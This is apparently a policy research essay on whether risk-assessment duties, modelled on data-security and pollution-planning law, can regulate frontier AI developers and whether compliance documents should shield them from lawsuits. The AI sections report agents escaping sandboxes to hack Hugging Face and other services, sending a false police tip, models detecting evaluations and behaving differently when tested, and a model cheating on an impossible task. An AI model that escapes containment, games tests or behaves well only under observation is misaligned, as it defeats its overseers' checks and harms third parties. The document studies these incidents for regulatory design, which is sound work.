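The theory fits some of the data-security record well. Facebook passed its assessments while it was violating its FTC order, and Commissioner Ohlhausen's dissent in the LifeLock case would have had the FTC defer to an outside assessor, much as judges deferred to personnel offices. The theory fits OCR's audits less well, because the auditors did not accept inadequate documents as compliance and some organisations had misunderstood the duty. Clearer instructions could have helped those organisations, but would not have stopped Facebook from violating its order.

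### Did vague duties strengthen privacy officers?

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applies Edelman's theory to privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies that meet broad legal duties with assessment forms, training and records, often using software from vendors that promise compliance. The people who do this work tend to see the risk as a fine or lawsuit against the company rather than harm to its users. Waldman also interviewed engineers and designers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that privacy officers' ideas often failed to reach the people building the products.

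Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), based on interviews with corporate privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers thought the vagueness of the FTC's standard had strengthened their position. If the law had been a fixed list of requirements, a company could have left compliance to junior staff. But nobody could be sure what the FTC would object to next, and breach notification laws made failures public, so senior managers wanted someone who could judge what customers would find unacceptable.

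*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compared five countries. Privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany, and less in France and Spain, where more of their work went into meeting regulators' formal requirements.

Both accounts could be right, since an officer may persuade the board and still have little effect on an engineer's daily work. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees were probably more influential than most privacy officers, and they had some reason to describe their role favorably. Waldman's interviews cannot show how common the failures are across the industry. Neither side measured whether people's data became safer.

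The disagreement still matters for designing a process duty because, if Bamberger and Mulligan are right, replacing a vague standard with a precise list could reduce the influence of employees who look for risks that aren't on the list.

### State laws that required pollution plans

The best evidence that a planning duty can reduce harm comes from factories. Around the early 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws requiring industrial plants to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the Massachusetts law, which requires a company to analyse how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan to use less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify that the plan meets the legal criteria. The company does not have to follow the plan.

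Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in the 14 states with planning laws to plants elsewhere. Toxic releases fell more at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing production so that it creates less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an estimate from an earlier version of the research that facilities under the planning laws cut their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities did. The effect appears to have faded after several years, perhaps because plants found the cheapest fixes in their first plans.

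This evidence is stronger than the survey of Massachusetts facilities because it includes plants that had no duty to plan. The extra source reduction also suggests that managers changed how their plants worked and did not just file documents.

However, the states chose whether to adopt these laws. Massachusetts did so after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Campaigners looked likely to win outright bans on many chemicals, and industry negotiated the planning law to avoid them. Some plants may have cut pollution because they feared bans would follow if they did not. If so, the result shows what a planning duty can do when companies face a credible threat of stricter rules.

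The plants also estimated and reported their own releases, and the federal government checked few of the figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that companies responded to fees and non-reporting penalties only when regulators could easily monitor the chemical.

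Data security lacks some of the advantages that pollution planning had. A plant can weigh the solvent it uses, and using less cuts its bills. Hazel, the hypothetical clinic, cannot count the breaches it has avoided, and a second login check does not lower its bills. Bennear's result is therefore most relevant to cheap fixes that an organisation has overlooked.

Three other studies that Coglianese and Nash review are less encouraging about planning on its own:

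- Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than facilities without one, but no significant difference in other areas.
- Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers that began in 1998. Participants did pollute less, but many of their improvements came before the programme started.
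- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied a federal effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston. Water quality improved significantly, but they credited much of this to the inspections and enforcement that came with the effort.

### Do named safeguards work better?

A regulator could require particular safeguards, such as encryption, instead of a plan. The 2025 HIPAA proposal would make encryption mandatory with limited exceptions. But Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found that hospitals with encryption software had slightly more publicised data losses than hospitals without it.

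Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach. After accounting for size, finances and other technology, hospitals with encryption software had a yearly chance of a publicised breach about 0.4 percentage points higher than hospitals without it (plausible range 0.14 to 0.65 points).

Hospitals with more sensitive data might be more likely both to buy encryption and to suffer a breach, so Miller and Tucker used differences between state laws. Many states required companies to notify people of a breach but made an exception for encrypted data, which gave hospitals there a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to their own risk. Encryption was still associated with more breaches in this analysis. The exception might also have led hospitals with encryption to report fewer of their data losses, but that would make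 encryption look more effective than it was.

The increase came from lost equipment and from fraud, while theft showed no clear change. Miller and Tucker had no data on how staff behaved, so they call their explanations speculative. Staff may take less care of a laptop if they believe its data is unreadable, and managers may pay less attention to which employees can open the files. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password. It also failed to protect the data of 28,400 patients of a Detroit hospital in 2006, when a thief took a laptop from the vehicle of a nurse who had kept the username and password with it.

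The study does not show that encrypting a laptop is useless. Its survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so M.D. Anderson, which had encryption tools but many unencrypted devices, could truthfully have answered yes. The results also count the loss of an encrypted laptop the same as the loss of an unencrypted one. Only eight of the publicised breaches involved hackers, so the study offers little guidance on ransomware.

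It does show that "use encryption" is a poorly written requirement. A rule that every portable device holding patient data must be encrypted, with its password kept separately, would be closer to the practice that protects patients.

Two larger sets of named safeguards have been in use for years, but little measured evidence shows whether they reduced breaches. One is Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation that New York's financial regulator applies to banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Miller (2024), in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, lists encryption, a second login check, incident-response plans and a yearly certification among the regulation's standards. Researchers could try to measure its effect by comparing firms that New York regulates with similar firms elsewhere, although a national company may well use the same safeguards in every state.

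The other is PCI DSS, a private standard that card companies such as Visa and Mastercard impose through contracts on businesses that handle card data. It has 12 main requirements and more than 200 detailed ones. When a merchant fails to comply, the card company fines the bank that processes the merchant's payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the merchant. Miller thinks this makes everyone involved more careful, but some merchants find the standard expensive, confusing and subjective.

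Passing a PCI assessment does not guarantee security. Target's chief executive said the retailer was certified in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing card numbers from its stores. But this is a single case, and certified retailers that avoid a breach do not make the news.

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are too often anecdotal. Much of the evidence on the five design features below is anecdotal too.

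### Precise duties

Precise duties are easier to perform and enforce. In OCR's audits, organisations did better on simple, specific tasks than on risk analysis. The LabMD ruling supports the point about enforcement, although it is only one appeals court decision. There is much less evidence that precision makes data safer, and Miller and Tucker's study shows how a requirement can specify the right technology without addressing how people use it.

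Pipeline regulation suggests how to decide what to specify. Engineers understand how steel pipes corrode, and a low-voltage current through the pipe prevents corrosion under a wide range of conditions, so US and Canadian regulators require operators to use one. The risk that someone will hit a pipe while digging depends on where the pipe runs, so US regulators require each operator to write a damage-prevention programme suited to its own pipes, as well as to join a call-before-you-dig system.

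A security rule could likewise combine the two. Stolen passwords threaten almost every organisation and a second login check helps almost everywhere, so a regulator can require that check. Only Hazel can discover that it has an old billing server full of patient files, so the rule should also require Hazel to look for such systems.

The main drawback of precise rules is that they go out of date, as the FTC's advice on changing passwords did. They can also make a company buy safeguards it does not need. But vague rules are hard for small organisations to follow. The National Academies report that when US regulators extended planning duties to hundreds of small gas utilities, many complained that they lacked the engineers to design their own programmes and said they preferred to be told what to do.

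### Checks on practice

A reviewer who reads only documents will miss that a safeguard exists only on paper, as with Change Healthcare's unprotected portal and M.D. Anderson's unencrypted devices. Angst's study of thousands of hospitals adds indirect evidence that reviewing documents is not enough. Direct evidence would come from testing systems at some regulated organisations, reviewing only the documents of others, and comparing their later breaches. No one appears to have done this for HIPAA or the FTC's orders.

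Testing can be quick. Suppose a hospital says all its laptops are encrypted, but 10% are not. An inspector who picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one unencrypted laptop. If only 1% are unencrypted, the chance falls to 18%. Sampling is likely to catch widespread neglect but miss a single forgotten portal. The inspector would need to scan every system that outsiders can reach to find that portal, and software can do most of the scanning.

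It is harder to test whether an organisation has judged its risks sensibly, because inspectors need to understand both its technology and business. Regulators would have to pay for that expertise, which federal meat inspectors often lacked.

### Independent assessors

The data-security evidence for making assessors more independent comes mainly from two companies, Google and Facebook, which both hired PwC. Facebook's case is damning, but we cannot tell from it how often assessors miss violations or whether hiring them differently would have helped.

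A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides much stronger evidence. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that changed this system for a randomly selected group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors then reported far fewer false passes, and the plants cut their pollution.

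Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the improvement was very probably due to the new system. But the trial changed several things at once, so it does not show that independent payment alone would be enough. Emissions are also easier to measure than the quality of a risk analysis, so two honest security assessors might still disagree, as the experts in the LabMD ruling did.

Using this system for FTC orders would require a fund and enough qualified assessors. A randomly assigned assessor would also need time to learn each company's systems, which would make assessments of large companies more expensive.

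### Enforcement before harm

Data-security regulators seldom penalise neglect until after a breach, as Miller notes, so their record offers little evidence of what earlier enforcement would achieve. The Charles River study suggests that inspections and enforcement can turn a planning effort into real improvement, but it covers only one river and pollution that officials could measure.

The cost depends on how many organisations a regulator must audit to make neglect more expensive than compliance. Suppose again that a risk analysis costs Hazel $10,000 a year. For six years without one, the most OCR could seek for a violation with reasonable cause is about $850,000. If it could collect that much, Hazel would need to face at least a 1.2% chance of an audit each year. Giving all 1.8 million regulated organisations that chance would take about 21,000 audits a year. OCR did 207 in its last completed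 round, which took two years.

The maximum penalty for wilful neglect is nearly $13 million, and about 1,400 audits a year would be enough in theory. But a small clinic could not pay that much, and OCR has to consider an organisation's finances when setting a penalty.

OCR could get more from a few audits by choosing the organisations that hold the most data. A few enormous breaches dominate the totals, so yearly tests of a few hundred large vendors and hospital systems could cover a large share of patients. Clinics like Hazel would still almost never be audited, which is another reason to give them simple, specific requirements.

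### Feedback from incidents

Publishing information about harm can get managers' attention. When US companies first had to report their toxic releases publicly, some executives were shocked to find their companies near the top of the list, according to Coglianese and Nash. In some of those companies, managers then set goals, trained staff and monitored pollution more closely. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees likewise thought that breach notification laws had increased their influence.

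The measured effects in data security are modest. Miller and Tucker cite a 2008 study by Romanosky and colleagues that found only weak effects of state notification laws on identity theft. In Miller and Tucker's own data, hospitals in states with a notification law were no less likely to have a publicised breach. But the laws may have helped journalists and volunteers discover breaches, which could hide a real fall in breaches.

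Companies also do not report every breach. Miller cites a survey of more than 400 security and technology professionals at large companies, in which 29.9% admitted to keeping a breach confidential.

A notification letter tells patients that someone has taken their data, but usually not which safeguard failed, so other hospitals can learn little from it. If regulators collected the technical cause of each breach, they could see which failures were most common and add the relevant safeguards to their rules. This would help keep precise duties up to date.

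Companies that fear lawsuits are reluctant to report candidly. A regulator could keep their explanations confidential and publish only the totals. Other companies would still learn from the failures, but customers and injured people would not find out which company had been careless.

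## Does the data-security record apply to AI developers?

The data-security record applies only in part to AI developers. So few companies develop the most capable models that a regulator could examine all of them closely, which OCR and the FTC could never do for the organizations they oversee. But a risk assessment is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and tests of AI models are much less reliable than tests of a hospital's laptops.

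| | Data security | Frontier AI | Effect on a process duty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to oversee | About 1.8 million organisations under HIPAA | About a dozen | Easier to enforce |
| Cost of an assessment | Can be a burden for a small clinic | Trivial next to a developer's revenue | Easier to justify |
| Basic safeguards | Experts agree on many | Experts agree on ordinary security, much less on controlling a model's behaviour | Harder to specify |
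| Measuring risk | Inspectors can test whether a safeguard works | Testers often cannot tell how capable or trustworthy a model is | Harder to judge an assessment |
| Harm | Hundreds of large breaches a year | Catastrophes too rare to count, though smaller incidents are common | More reason to act early, but harder to show that acting worked |

### A dozen companies instead of 1.8 million

OCR had 91 investigators in 2023, who could audit only a tiny share of the organisations under HIPAA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found 12 AI companies with published frameworks, so a regulator with 91 investigators could assign seven full time to each. They could sit in on tests, interview engineers and check that promised safeguards work. But they would need rare expertise, and the regulator would have to compete with the developers to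 hire them.

Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than for healthcare providers. A large developer under SB 53 has more than $500 million in revenue, so the $400,000 assessment that Alder considered skipping would cost less than 0.1% of its revenue. Hazel, the three-doctor clinic, would find it much harder to spare $10,000 a year.

Smaller fines can also work under close supervision. Alder would take its $20 million precaution only if it faced a fine above $30 million when the regulator had a 50% chance of catching the omission. If the regulator always caught it, a fine just above $15 million would be enough, though that is still 15 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. But the regulator would have to recognise that a precaution was missing, which is harder than noticing a missing document.

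Some of the organisations that did badly in OCR's audits had misunderstood what the rule required. Frontier developers employ lawyers and safety specialists, so they are less likely to fail mainly because they misunderstand a rule. The FTC's experience with Facebook, which passed its assessments while allegedly violating its order, is probably a better guide to how they will behave than OCR's experience with clinics.

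It is harder to learn whether a duty works when it applies to so few companies. Bennear had data on 31,000 factories, enough to compare those that had to write pollution plans with those elsewhere that did not. Nobody can make a similar comparison with a dozen AI developers, most of which are subject to the same laws.

### Known safeguards and uncertain risks

Part of an AI developer's job is ordinary security. Developers have to protect model weights from theft, isolate models during dangerous tests, and detect if a model gets out. A regulator could specify safeguards for these tasks, much as the FTC's Safeguards Rule does for financial firms.

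A hacking incident in July 2026 involved failures of this kind. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack.

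It is much harder to measure how dangerous an AI model is than to assess the risk of a laptop theft. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, to try to establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR (2026) could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks, although the results were consistent with steady progress rather than a sudden jump. Hazel knows what its laptop can do and has to judge only how likely someone is to steal it.

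The harms that most worry lawmakers are also too rare to show whether assessments help. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a process duty would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 89% without the duty and 94% with it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the duty had worked. Researchers disagreed about HIPAA's effect even with thousands of breaches to study.

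Smaller incidents are easier to count, and many have occurred in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) lists several besides the Hugging Face attack: OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

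Such incidents can lead a developer to correct an assessment that was too optimistic. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Weil's proposal for punitive damages also depends on near misses like these.

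However, incident counts, like breach counts, depend on what companies notice and disclose. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If one developer reports 80 incidents and another reports five, the first may simply have looked harder.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to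 the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can detect signs of a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it behaves well because it detects those signs, the developer's assessment will describe only how it behaves when they are present. Checking whether a laptop is encrypted doesn't raise this problem, because the inspection cannot change the result. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it.

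Suppose Birch tests its model 1,000 times and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests resemble ordinary use, Birch can be 95% confident that the model behaves dangerously in less than about 0.3% of ordinary uses. But suppose the model identified 960 of those runs as likely tests, and its good behaviour in them is not evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. That leaves 40 informative runs, from which Birch can rule out only rates above about 7% with the same confidence. Birch could still truthfully report 1,000 tests and no failures in its written assessment.

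That is the worst case. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count. Most may also count if the model is just as suspicious during ordinary work. Birch has to measure the effect of suspicion, as well as how often it occurs, to know how much its tests are worth.

Anthropic has measured part of this for Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity for cases where it treated a situation as a test and this affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed this, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or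 even whether it made the model look better or worse. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results.

Outside testers have had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo thought the result provided little evidence, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internal workings.

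Cheating can also spoil a test. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. AISI searches for cheating with an automated monitor but treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. A good score may therefore overstate a model's skill.

A candid assessment can disclose such problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A regulator that checks only whether an assessment exists would accept the report with or without that disclosure.

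A better duty would make developers estimate how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects their results, let outside testers check the estimate, and compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use. It would also need to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. HIPAA requires organisations to reduce risks to a reasonable level, which assumes they can roughly judge those risks, but an AI developer may honestly conclude that it can't. Unless the law then requires a step such as delaying or limiting the release, the developer can document its uncertainty and release the model anyway.

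### Do developers follow their own frameworks?

Researchers have mostly had to judge developers' promises from outside the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed rubric for eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, and scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were particularly low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

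A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about that security, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a company's weights are easy to steal. The commitments were also broader than today's frontier AI frameworks, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well developers follow those frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

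This supports the concern that SB 53 rewards modest promises. A framework with no numerical limit is hard to violate, so a developer could score poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment while fully complying with the law.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for individual breaches. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which developers fail to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A list of alleged breaches shows where the wording of developers' promises is open to dispute, but not how often developers keep them.

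### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

One of the Midas Project's allegations could have become the first test of SB 53. It concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework, and that OpenAI was activating the associated safeguards. Some accounts say the model had reached the High level, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of that.

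The Midas Project argues that the High classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It says OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release. If the framework required them, releasing the model without them could have violated SB 53.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

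The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous.

A court would have to decide what the framework required and whether the model was autonomous enough for that requirement to apply. Two qualified experts could easily disagree about the second question, as in the LabMD ruling. OpenAI also wrote the framework, chose the proxy tests and interpreted the results. If a regulator deferred to OpenAI on all three, the company would largely determine what the law required of it, much as employers did in Edelman's account of discrimination law.

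The Midas Project's later complaint, about OpenAI's Astra models, alleges that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint may be easier to resolve, because a court can determine whether OpenAI published a document much more easily than it can measure a model's autonomy.

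### What California's attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

The California Attorney General's Office acted publicly after the Hugging Face attack. It opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16.

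The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and now wants the law strengthened. An incident can therefore be serious enough to prompt a major lawsuit without triggering a law aimed at catastrophes.

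Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Other states may also act. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter from several attorneys general who believe OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws.

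If Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI's policies did not reflect its practice, just as UnitedHealth's policy on login checks did not before the Change Healthcare attack. California's enforcement has also followed the pattern in data security. The state sued within four months of an attack but brought no visible case after a complaint about missing safeguards.

### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC can apply its ban on unfair and deceptive practices to AI without a new statute. Its 2023 case against Rite Aid is the closest it has come to enforcing a process duty for AI. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of stealing.

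The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. It said Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before using it, adequately consider the risk of misidentifying people, including the greater risk for some racial groups, or track how often the system was wrong. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected. Rite Aid must test and monitor any similar system it uses afterwards.

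Rite Aid's failure to test resembles Alder's missing assessment, but the FTC acted after the system had harmed customers. The FTC took a different approach to Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate detailed product reviews from very little information. In 2024, it alleged that the tool gave users a way to deceive shoppers with false reviews, and its order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service.

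The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the agency to review past orders that might hold back AI.

Although the FTC did not accuse Rytr of skipping a risk assessment, the reversal matters for developers because many AI risks involve someone else misusing a model. The FTC now seems reluctant to treat the possibility of misuse as unfair without stronger evidence of injury. A developer like Alder, which skipped its assessment but injured nobody, might therefore face little risk of FTC action unless it had also misled customers about its precautions.

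The FTC can demand a developer's internal documents and compel testimony, then compare the developer's safety claims with its test results. But a first violation would probably still lead to an order rather than a fine.

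## Should documented compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

Documents alone are a poor reason to stop an injured person from suing. M.D. Anderson had risk analyses and Facebook had favourable assessments, but neither prevented the problems they were meant to prevent. There is a better case for giving legal credit to companies that can show working safeguards, and lawmakers can do that without granting immunity.

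Suppose the user injured by cleaning advice from Birch's model sues the company. The law could treat Birch's testing records as ordinary evidence, presume from them that Birch took care unless the user proves otherwise, or let them bar the lawsuit even if the user could show that Birch had been careless. A more limited law might leave the user's compensation unchanged but protect Birch from punitive damages or reduce a regulator's fine.

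### The missing radios

US courts generally don't let an industry set its own standard of care. The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case named after one of two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast a storm warning by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied one at the time.

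Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in 1932, held the tugs liable anyway. A suitable receiver was cheap, and the warning would have given the captains time to take shelter. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that courts "must in the end say what is required" because a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

For AI, this means a cheap and effective precaution can be part of reasonable care even if no developer takes it. Under a safe harbour based on industry custom, the tugs' owner could have escaped liability by showing that its rivals had no radios either. A safe harbour based on a company's own safety plan would set an even lower standard, because the company wouldn't have to match its rivals.

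The case about the missing radios was easy, but a court would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have spent another month testing a model. The better arguments for safe harbours start from that difficulty.

### What protection is worth to Alder

Alder, the developer in the earlier example, could spend $20 million a year to halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion harm. It can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected damages under strict liability are $10 million a year. Full protection from lawsuits is therefore worth $10 million a year to Alder.

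If $200,000 of documents earns that protection, Alder will buy them and come out $9.8 million ahead, but the chance of a catastrophe will still be 1 in 1,000. Alder will also lose its financial reason to take cheaper precautions, because it will have no damages to reduce. Without the protection, it would pay up to $5 million a year to halve the risk, since that would halve its expected damages.

If only the $20 million precaution earns the protection, Alder will decline, because it would pay $20 million to save $10 million. But the same offer could work for a precaution that also halved the risk and cost $8 million. Under strict liability alone, Alder would not take this precaution, because its expected damages would fall by only $5 million. If the precaution earned full protection, Alder would save $10 million, so it would accept.

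The table shows how each arrangement changes Alder's incentives. The last column gives the fine at which the $20 million precaution would break even, assuming, as before, a 50% chance that a regulator would catch Alder skipping it.

| Arrangement | Expected damages without the precaution | Damages saved by taking it | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10 million | $5 million | $30 million |
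| Documents halve the victims' chance of winning | $5 million | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Documents bar all lawsuits | $0 | $0 | $40 million |
| Only the precaution bars lawsuits | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

When documents protect a developer from lawsuits, the regulator's job is harder because fines have to replace the incentive that damages provided. The second row, a rough version of a rebuttable presumption, probably understates the value of real safety work, because victims would find it harder to prove that Alder was careless if it had taken the precaution.

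If Alder had full protection from lawsuits, it would stop taking the precautions that cost less than $5 million. Its victims would get nothing from Alder, losing $10 billion in compensation that would have covered only a tenth of their losses. A defender of full protection could fairly reply that little is lost in the case of the $20 million precaution, because damages were never going to make Alder take it.

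American nuclear law also limits what an operator must pay, but it provides better for victims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* says this ensures quick compensation, although the cap does not reduce the danger itself. It proposes a similar model for AI, in which developers certified for rigorous safety practices would have their liability capped. This would at least leave some money to compensate victims.

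### What SB 3444 would accept

Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, is the clearest example of a full bar to lawsuits against AI developers. The bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

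A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release.

The bill would protect developers only when the harm was very large. If an attack using Alder's model seriously injured 99 people and did little property damage, the victims could sue Alder for negligence. If it seriously injured one more person, the bill could bar all 100 from suing. Birch's injured user could still sue, because one injury is far below the threshold.

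The protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including testing, safeguards and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. For each threshold, the developer must give an "illustrative summary" of what it "may" do. Alder could write that it may delay the release, add safeguards or do more testing. That would commit it to none of these steps, so an injured person could hardly prove that it had failed to adhere to the protocol.

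The developer must also describe how it will monitor for critical harm after release, but the protection requires adherence only before release. Alder could stop monitoring its model a week after release without violating that condition, and victims would then have to argue that stopping was reckless.

The bill waives both documents if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A court could still ask whether that expectation was reasonable. But even with its hardest tasks, METR struggled to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so a developer that had tested lightly might plausibly report that it foresaw no difference.

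Redactions would make the documents harder to check. Developers could remove whatever was necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information", and the bill does not require them to explain what they removed or keep a full copy. A journalist reading Alder's protocol might not be able to tell whether a blacked-out page concealed a detailed testing plan or a vague one.

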